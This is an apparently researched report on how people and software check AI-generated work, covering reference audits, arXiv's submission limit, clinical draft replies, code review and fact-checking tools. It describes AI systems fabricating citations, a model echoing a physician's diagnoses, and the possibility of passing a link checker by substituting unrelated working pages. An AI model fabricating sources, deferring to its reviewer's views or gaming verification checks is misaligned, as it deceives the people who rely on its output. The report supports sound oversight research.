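Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The software checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors can pass. It also accepts a title that Google Scholar shows as cited in several papers, so an invented reference can count as real once enough authors have copied it. The audit does not cover unsupported citations. Yin and colleagues call their figure conservative, probably rightly. It is less clear whether the number has grown since August 2025, because newer models with web search seem to fabricate fewer references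 but researchers are posting more papers.

The audit also followed the references through two stages of human review. The team, which included arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and they stopped the other 21.2% by rejecting papers that probably had other faults as well, so these figures don't measure how well source-checking works.

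Journals have more opportunity to check, since editors, peer reviewers and the authors themselves can all remove invented references before publication. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The sample includes only papers that a journal accepted, so it misses any fabrications in papers that journals rejected. Some of the unmatched references may also have been real but obscure works, which an editor would be right to leave in.

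So many hallucinated references survive partly because they are rare. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, a moderator would have to look up about 256 references to find one, which would take more than four hours at a minute each. Moderators also cannot save time by concentrating on a few terrible papers. Over the period studied, the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points.

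AI also seems to have increased output most among authors whose work most needed checking. On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025, their output had risen 1.93-fold relative to that group, closing much of the gap.

### Limiting submissions instead of adding reviewers

When reviewers can't keep up, an organisation can restrict what reaches them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or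 about 22 for every 100 papers.

arXiv's moderators are volunteers, so it cannot simply pay them to work longer. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as explaining that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can then wait for days or weeks. Submitters may also have no more than three papers in the queue at once. arXiv had already tried milder measures, including a rule in January 2026 that new authors need an endorsement from an established one.

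October's total was still higher than September's, at about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by less than 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,355. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month, so the limit may have slowed them slightly, though one month is too short to tell.

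The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) noted that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. The limit may spare moderators some of the worst papers, but it will do little about hallucinated references, which are spread thinly across papers by many authors.

### When checking a draft takes longer than writing

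Review can also use up the time that AI was supposed to save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. An AI drafted replies to their patients' messages, but staff used only 19.4% of the drafts overall. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%.

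The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% usage rate covers only messages that got a reply, staff used about 4 of every 100 drafts. The unused drafts still appeared and added to what staff had to read. Even so, the drafts cut turnaround time by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps to handle messages. Turnaround time includes periods when nobody is working on the message, so the faster turnaround doesn't show that staff did less work.

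Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger study from July 2026. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and built a tool to compare AI drafts with what clinicians would write. They tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the medication might require a change in diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

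Whether a draft saves time depends on how much of it the physician has to replace. Let w be the time needed to write a reply from scratch, r the time needed to read and check the draft, and e the share that needs rewriting. If rewriting is as slow as writing, the draft saves time when

r + ew < w, or e < 1 − r/w.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, thinks a physician who has to edit 75% of a draft may lose time, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when less than 30% needs editing. If the break-even point lies between those figures, reading and checking a draft takes 25% to 70% as long as writing one. These are one clinician's estimates, and the researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes. They found that adapting a model to individual physicians' style cut the amount of editing by 26%.

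A better model reduces e, but r remains if the physician still reads every draft carefully. Skipping the careful reading is the easiest way to save time, and many of the physicians in Biro's study sent faulty drafts unedited.

### Twice as much code, with no more of it undone

Software seems to offer a counterexample, because human review fell far behind and nothing obvious went wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product.

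| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled, and the company's total output tripled because it also had more developers. The number of code reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Yet reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Soon after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

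AI may not account for the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, they attributed a roughly 1.5-fold gain to each developer's own use of AI. But they found little sign that developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The shift in review is weaker in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI research code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the researchers call fleet operators,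 the review rate was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%.

Automatic tests could explain why less human review did so little visible harm. Many software teams run tests on every proposed change and block it if one fails. These tests take almost no effort to repeat, are equally thorough each time, and check what the code does rather than how plausible it looks. There is no equivalent test for a doctor's message or a consultant's report. If tests were already catching most of the serious faults at this company, it could lose half of its written human reviews without many more faults getting through.

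He and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of tests, so this remains a hypothesis. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and the coding models themselves improved during the study. Human review may also have prevented few reverts, since people were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment. A study could test the hypothesis by comparing code that has thorough tests with code that has few, as human review declines in both.

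Reverts may also be a poor measure of quality. Developers usually revert a change when it breaks something quickly and visibly. They may repair a smaller fault with a new pull request, and a security hole or a confusing design can stay in the code for years. For this reason, He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and note that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

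The number of reverts can also grow when their share of pull requests does not. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share fell even though developers were undoing more changes than before. Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and with fewer people reading the code closely, some faults that would once have led to a revert may remain in the product.

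## Which changes to screens and procedures help reviewers?

An organisation that cannot add reviewers can still change what its reviewers see on screen and the order in which they work. Such a change helps if reviewers catch more errors without rejecting more true claims, but many changes only make people more or less willing to accept what the AI tells them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several types of data, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was right in about two-thirds of those trials. More detailed displays changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

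### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi's group had found that flawed advice lowered AI-trained physicians' scores by 14 points. In June 2026 it posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a remedy. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or almost as large as the 14 points lost in the first trial.

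According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. GPT-5.1 is also the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, which gave the advice, so only two of the three raters were independent of that system.

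The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, because one group had both and the other had neither. Separating them would take two more groups, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the light. The light seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and so could not show which recommendations were flawed. The light also takes more computation, since three models have to rate every recommendation.

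A green light on a wrong answer gives the physician a reason to stop checking. Suppose physicians catch 60% of errors without a light, 90% when the light is red or orange, and 20% when it is green. If a share g of wrong answers gets a green light, they catch

0.9(1 − g) + 0.2g = 0.9 − 0.7g

of the errors, which is worse than having no light once g exceeds about 43%. The rule that green requires 100% confidence should keep g low. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and the rating models may find those easier to spot than a mistake they would all have made. The lights may therefore be less reliable in ordinary use than they were in the trial.

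### Highlighting what the model is unsure about

An assistant can also mark the parts of its answer that it is least sure of, so that reviewers know where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 US graduates who had no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. Participants could open the links in its answers or search Google. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw individual words shaded red. Treating the AI's answer as the claim under review gives these rates:

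| Display | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 48% | 17% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 45% | 23% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 48% | 18% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 43% | 11% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people agreed more with both its right and wrong answers. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word, which measures how predictable the word was. A model may split its probability between "drug" and "medicine" while giving a high probability to the wrong dose.

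Showing scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown. (A breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies a rate below 32%.) Participants may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, similarly warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Uncertainty measures based on whether a model repeats its claims are lowest when it makes the same false claim every time, so the most confident hallucinations stay unmarked. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and highlighting may work better with a model whose measured uncertainty matches its errors more closely. Until a developer has shown that match for its model, reviewers should not skip the unmarked text.

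### Putting the evidence beside the claim

A supporting quotation next to each claim saves the reviewer from searching the source. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Irons and colleagues. People who saw three paragraphs from the article caught about twice as many errors as those who read an AI's explanation. They also worked faster and found the task less demanding than people who had the whole article.

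Participants who saw only short extracts, however, rejected more right answers than people with the full article did, perhaps because the extracts did not contain enough information to confirm them. The software chose the paragraphs that shared the most important words with the AI's answer, and participants could not open the rest of the article. For lists and summaries, people with the full article also seemed to do better, though the difference could be chance. A display that links each extract to its place in the full source would let reviewers read further.

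The assistant also has to supply a suitable quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models answer clinical questions from a set of guidelines and quote the passages that supported each claim. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it proves the claim. The best systems, such as GPT-5.4, gave exact and sufficient evidence for only about 75% of their claims. The reviewer would have to go back to the guideline for the rest, but a missing quotation at least shows where to start.

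Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning instead of its evidence has had mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting passages had no notable effect on it. But *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped 101 US radiologists diagnose cases from scans and short descriptions, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Radiologists can compare each step with the scan, which may be why reasoning helped them but not the people in the tutoring study, who had less to check it against.

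### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. This should reduce anchoring on the AI's answer, but it takes longer and may make the reviewer stubborn when the AI is right.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 student teachers in China to three groups and analysed results for 218. For each classroom scenario, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. To be correct, both had to match an expert panel's choices. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished assignments. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random. The table shows how often participants chose both the right plan and the right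 reason.

| Procedure | Misleading advice | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the AI's advice | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| See the AI's advice first | 37.3% | 66.2% |

Answering first removed most of the harm from bad advice. Participants who did so performed about as well with misleading advice as the third group, which had no AI. Answering first did not clearly hurt performance when the advice was sound.

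A trial with doctors was less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw it first, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who answered first scored 8.9 points lower. They also took about a minute longer per case.

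These results can both be right, because the value of answering first depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of Yan's advice was misleading, whereas GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group of doctors. In Yan's experiment, answering first gained 16.2 points on misleading advice and lost 1.0 on sound advice. If a share p of the advice is wrong, it improves overall accuracy when

16.2p > 1.0(1 − p),

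or when p is above about 6%. The loss on sound advice is too uncertain for this to be more than a rough guide, but the benefit clearly shrinks as models improve.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three other measures meant to make people think first did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Showing the advice only when it contradicts the person's own answer would save reading time. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed advice shown this way less often, but their overall performance did not differ significantly.

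A reviewer can answer part of the question before reading the AI's version, even when writing a full 100-page report first is impractical. A physician could note the most dangerous possible cause of a patient's symptoms before opening the AI's draft reply, which might have helped the physicians who missed the child's ketoacidosis. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this. Seeing a model's two best answers helped people only when the model was right, while answering smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers did not have that drawback.

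Another option is to make reviewers give reasons after they see a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight GPT-4.1 suggestions for improving an essay, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only clicked accept or reject, and accepted sound suggestions just as readily. Clicking on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself, since 31% of the students who only clicked accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a group that could accept everything at once.

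Among students who did not accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of about five minutes, compared with two for those who did not. Writing reasons also led to little source-checking. One flawed suggestion relied on a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. More of them complained that the theory was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, so they might have accepted a fabricated source that agreed with them. A more specific instruction, such as "open the source and copy the sentence that supports this", would make it harder to accept a fabricated source.

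The wording of a prompt affects how well it works, and users don't always prefer the most effective one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a prompt about the assumptions in an AI's plan reduced overreliance the most among 214 participants, without adding to their mental load. Participants found a prompt that posed "what if" questions more helpful.

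### What a spot check can find

When there is too much to read, a reviewer may check a few items at random. Suppose a report has 40 citations, two of them bad, and the reviewer checks five. The chance that all five are good is

(38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) × (35/37) × (34/36) ≈ 0.76,

so the reviewer has only a 24% chance of finding a bad one. The next table assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad citation whenever they check it.

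| Citations checked | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 27 | 90% | 45% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

Checking a small sample of citations is therefore a poor way to clear a document for use. If 45% of the citations in a very long list were bad, a reviewer who checked five at random would still find no errors about one time in 20.

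Random samples are much better for estimating an error rate. If an organisation checks a random 400 citations from a collection of 10,000 and finds 20 bad ones, the rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The margin would be almost the same for a collection of a million, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample. An estimate this precise is enough to compare two products, notice that a new version has become worse, or send a whole batch back for correction. The checkers have to be thorough, though, because if they catch only 60% of bad citations and raise no false alarms, a true rate of 5% will look like 3%.

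*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for AI companies' own research. Companies would review random samples of AI-generated work and report how many items had defects, how serious the defects were and how long they took to find.

Every item needs a check when one error can do serious harm, as with drug doses or the cases cited in a court filing. A lawyer can quickly look up every case. If there isn't time to read them all, it makes sense to start with the ones the argument depends on. Those cases aren't a random sample, though, so the lawyer can't use their error rate to estimate the rate for the rest.

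### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught or missed the threat. Many countries require such systems, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use them to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Real threats are so rare that an airport could not otherwise measure a screener's hit rate.

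An organisation could plant errors in AI-written reports in the same way. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers catch 30, a hit rate of 60%. If they also find 24 real errors, the reports probably contained about 24/0.6 = 40, so about 16 remain. Ordinary review gives no such estimate, because nobody knows what share of the errors the reviewers catch.

The estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors at the same rate as real ones. If the reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the reports contained about 80 real errors and 56 remain. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the inserted threat images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. Invented case names would be a poor test of whether reviewers notice a missing drug interaction.

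Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though probably more through feedback and the knowledge that a test may come at any time than by making errors common. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 claims with 100 real ones would raise the error rate only from 1% to about 2%, which is still low enough to make people miss more, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

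Planted errors also create work for the people who write them and the reviewers who check them, and any that stay in the final report become new falsehoods. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, calls for establishing the right answer independently and keeping a verified copy before introducing one known error. An organisation that does the same can restore the original text, whatever the reviewer did.

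Regulators could ask for results from such tests. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to assess the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. One is a checklist of items such as whether the person in charge has had training and whether there is a stop button. The other is a study of whether that person detects faulty outputs. The physicians in Qazi's first trial would have met the training requirement but might have failed such a study.

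### When a second reviewer helps

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% independently, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In practice they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a hit rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a hit rate of 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they miss

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7)/2 = 25%.

If both reviewers trust the same fluent draft and miss the same 40% of errors, the second review adds work but catches no more errors. It may also add false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of the other, almost 10% of true claims will be flagged at least once.

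A second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusions may repeat them, and AI models can do this too. The system that Everett and colleagues tested was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received the physician's answers along with the case, compared with 3% when it went first. A physician who took that agreement as confirmation would often have been relying on a repetition of their own opinion.

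*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for complying with the AI Act, and one item is whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could answer yes even if the second person only approves the first person's decision. The Arizona law firm's four-step review would also have satisfied this item.

Two reviewers are more useful if the second cannot see the first's marks and starts from different material. One could check the draft's citations while the other reads the main sources without the draft and lists what a good answer should contain. The second reviewer might then notice a missing warning that neither would have found by rereading the draft.

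## How much checking can software and the assistant take over?

Software can act as a second reviewer. It can test every link in a long report within minutes, and it checks the last link as thoroughly as the first. It is much better at checking whether a source exists than at judging whether the source supports a claim. The assistant can also help, for example by quoting its sources and declining to guess.

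### Testing the links

urlhealth, the link-checking tool from Rao and colleagues, is only 83 lines of code. It requests a web address and labels it live if a page opens. If the server replies that no such page exists, the tool looks for an archived copy to tell stale links from invented ones, as the team did in its audit. Any other result, such as a timeout or a site that blocks automated visitors, counts as unknown.

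The team gave the tool to three models and asked each 435 questions written by experts. A model that got a bad result could look for another source and test that one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 used the tool while searching and writing, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could use it only after finishing its answer.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
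|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The unknown links make these results look slightly better than they are. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about 2% of all the links from Claude and GPT-5.1 would be dead but labelled unknown, more than the tool confirmed as broken.

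The tool also depends on the model to act on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken. A developer could have ordinary software delete flagged links after the model finishes. Rao and colleagues also suggest preventing broken links by letting an assistant output only the addresses of pages it has visited.

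A model can pass the urlhealth check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens. The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and the research agents that Onweller and colleagues studied often cited working pages that did not support the claims.

### When several models name the same work

Naser's audit of 69,557 citations tested whether agreement between models can help identify real references without a database lookup. Ten models listed scholarly references from memory, answering each request three times. Naser then compared how often the databases confirmed titles named by several models with how often they confirmed titles named by only one.

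| Who named the title | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| The same model, in one of three attempts | 28.6% |
| The same model, in at least two of three attempts | 88.9% |

Agreement between answers is evidence that a cited paper exists, because invented titles tend to change from one attempt to the next. Different models can reproduce the title of a well-known paper because the paper appears many times in their training text.

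Naser calls the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model. This overstates the benefit because the 16.5% covers only titles that no other model named. Across the whole audit, the databases confirmed 58% of citations. Naser also required a close match, and most of the citations that failed seem to be real works with garbled details, so many of the titles that only one model named may belong to real papers.

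Keeping only the titles that models agreed on would produce a list of famous papers. Depending on the model, the typical confirmed reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the fields Naser studied. Related models also tend to share references, so agreement between two models from one company is weaker evidence. On a scale from 0 (no titles in common) to 1 (identical lists), GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.54, while most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25.

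Agreement on a title does not show that the work supports the claim, or even that it is relevant. A database lookup has the same limitation but took about a second per citation, so it usually makes more sense than questioning three models. Naser also trained a classifier to spot fabrications from the text of the citation alone. Given one confirmed and one unconfirmed citation from a model that was not in its training data, the classifier picked out the unconfirmed one about 83% of the time on average. It could help a reviewer decide which references to look up first, but it is too unreliable for rejecting any.

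### Checking each claim

Most automatic fact-checkers split an answer into separate facts, search for evidence on each, and have a model compare each fact with the evidence. The sentence "A 2021 trial of 4,000 patients found that the drug halved strokes" contains at least three facts: the date, the number of patients and the result. If the trial had only 400 patients, the checker can flag the number of patients and accept the rest.

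This works less well for research reports. The evidence for one sentence may be spread across a whole paper, and a fact taken out of its paragraph may lose a necessary qualification. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such reports called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the entire report to understand the claim, searches for relevant documents and summarises them, then looks in each document for details its summary omits. It searches again if the evidence is still insufficient, up to a set limit, and then gives a verdict with reasons.

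The team compared it with other checkers on 621 claims from 15 research reports. In the table, any unsupported claim counts as an error. The hit rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 80% | 59% | 55.9% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 20% | 1% | 69.1% |
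| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 75% | 12% | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 80% | 8% | 87.2% |

SAFE, an older checker that relies on short extracts from search results, caught as many errors as the best system. But it also flagged most of the supported claims, because it often treated a failed search as a lack of support. GPT-Researcher, a research agent the team adapted for checking, made the opposite mistake and accepted documents as support when they were merely on the right topic.

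DeepFact-Eval probably had an advantage in this test, since experts had used its verdicts to help revise the answer key. But it also did well on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, where it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

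### Experts with and without a checker

Huang and colleagues also tested PhD-level specialists, who proposed research questions in fields where they had published and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers already knew the answers for 143 of the claims to be checked, and had planted errors in 120 of those, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew that the claims included hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them.

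The reviewers judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143) without an AI checker's verdicts. They caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got right. They then reviewed the checker's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with them. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

The first of these rounds shows where the improvement came from. The checker, an agent running on GPT-4.1, was right about 104 of the hidden claims, while the experts were right about 87.

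| First judgments | Claims | Experts right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the experts right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the checker's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. They did much better than the lay participants given GPT-3.5's explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues, perhaps because the experts knew the field and had already formed a view. But the review did not correct claims that both the experts and the checker had judged wrongly. The study had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from checking again.

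How reliably people check claims also depends on what they are asked to check. For *DEER* (2025), two evaluators separately judged whether cited documents supported 100 claims. Their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They only had to compare each claim with one document, while Huang's experts had to compare claims with the wider literature. The agreement does not prove that either evaluator was accurate, because both could have made the same mistakes.

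### Can models verify what they cannot recall?

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models can often recognise facts they can't produce unaided, an ability an AI checker needs to be of much use. When asked for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time without web search. When given proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

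Verifying is easier partly because the model only has to choose between yes and no, while producing a score requires getting every digit right. The researchers also trained small open-weight models on invented facts, and the models learned to verify each fact before they could state it. Most models became good at both with enough training text, but even leading models could do neither when there was very little, as for old lottery numbers.

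A checker with those rates would still raise many false alarms. If 10 of 100 claims were false, it would flag about 9 of them, along with 18 of the 90 true ones. That may be good enough for deciding what to check first, but not for rejecting claims automatically.

Models are also poor at detecting outdated facts. When the researchers changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to accept the wrong song for a music chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week. A model checking an election answer from memory might approve last year's registration deadline.

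Giving the models more time to reason did not solve these problems, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Using a second company's model helps only partly. On stock prices, Google's and OpenAI's models were each right over 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. Davidson and colleagues did not test models that can search, which could at least look up the current deadline.

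### Linking each claim to its evidence

An assistant can save a reviewer time by recording the evidence for each claim as it writes. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing this evidence as a network that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection shows whether one item supports or contradicts the other. A reviewer could then see which statements the assistant read in a source and which it inferred.

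They also propose four measures of how easy a report is to check:

- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

If a report's sources disagree on two points and the report mentions one, its contradiction transparency is 50%. That figure is hard to measure because someone has to find the conflicts the report left out.

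Rasheed and colleagues propose this and illustrate it with a constructed example, so nobody yet knows how much time it would save. If the assistant writes the links itself, it can get them wrong, and a checker still has to compare each link with its source. Rasheed and colleagues also warn that an AI reviewer often works from the same evidence as the AI that wrote the report, so it can confirm that the report is consistent with that evidence but miss a mistake in how the evidence was collected.

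The assistant should also report the steps that failed. A source behind a paywall may well support a claim, so writing "I could not open this source" is more useful to a reviewer than citing it confidently or saying nothing. Exact quotations also help, because software can search the source for them.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Most tests do not score models that way. Of ten popular evaluations examined in the paper, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although over three-quarters of o4-mini's answers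 were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

The researchers suggest subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, a model with probability p of being right gains on average

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 the model should be more than 50% sure, and with penalties of 3 and 9 it should be more than 75% and 90% sure.

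A test of the idea used 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models from late 2025. To reduce errors, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table's shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, one attempt | Wrong, one attempt | Right, with agreement check | Wrong, with agreement check |
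|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The agreement check cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions came with a stated penalty, the check raised every model's score.

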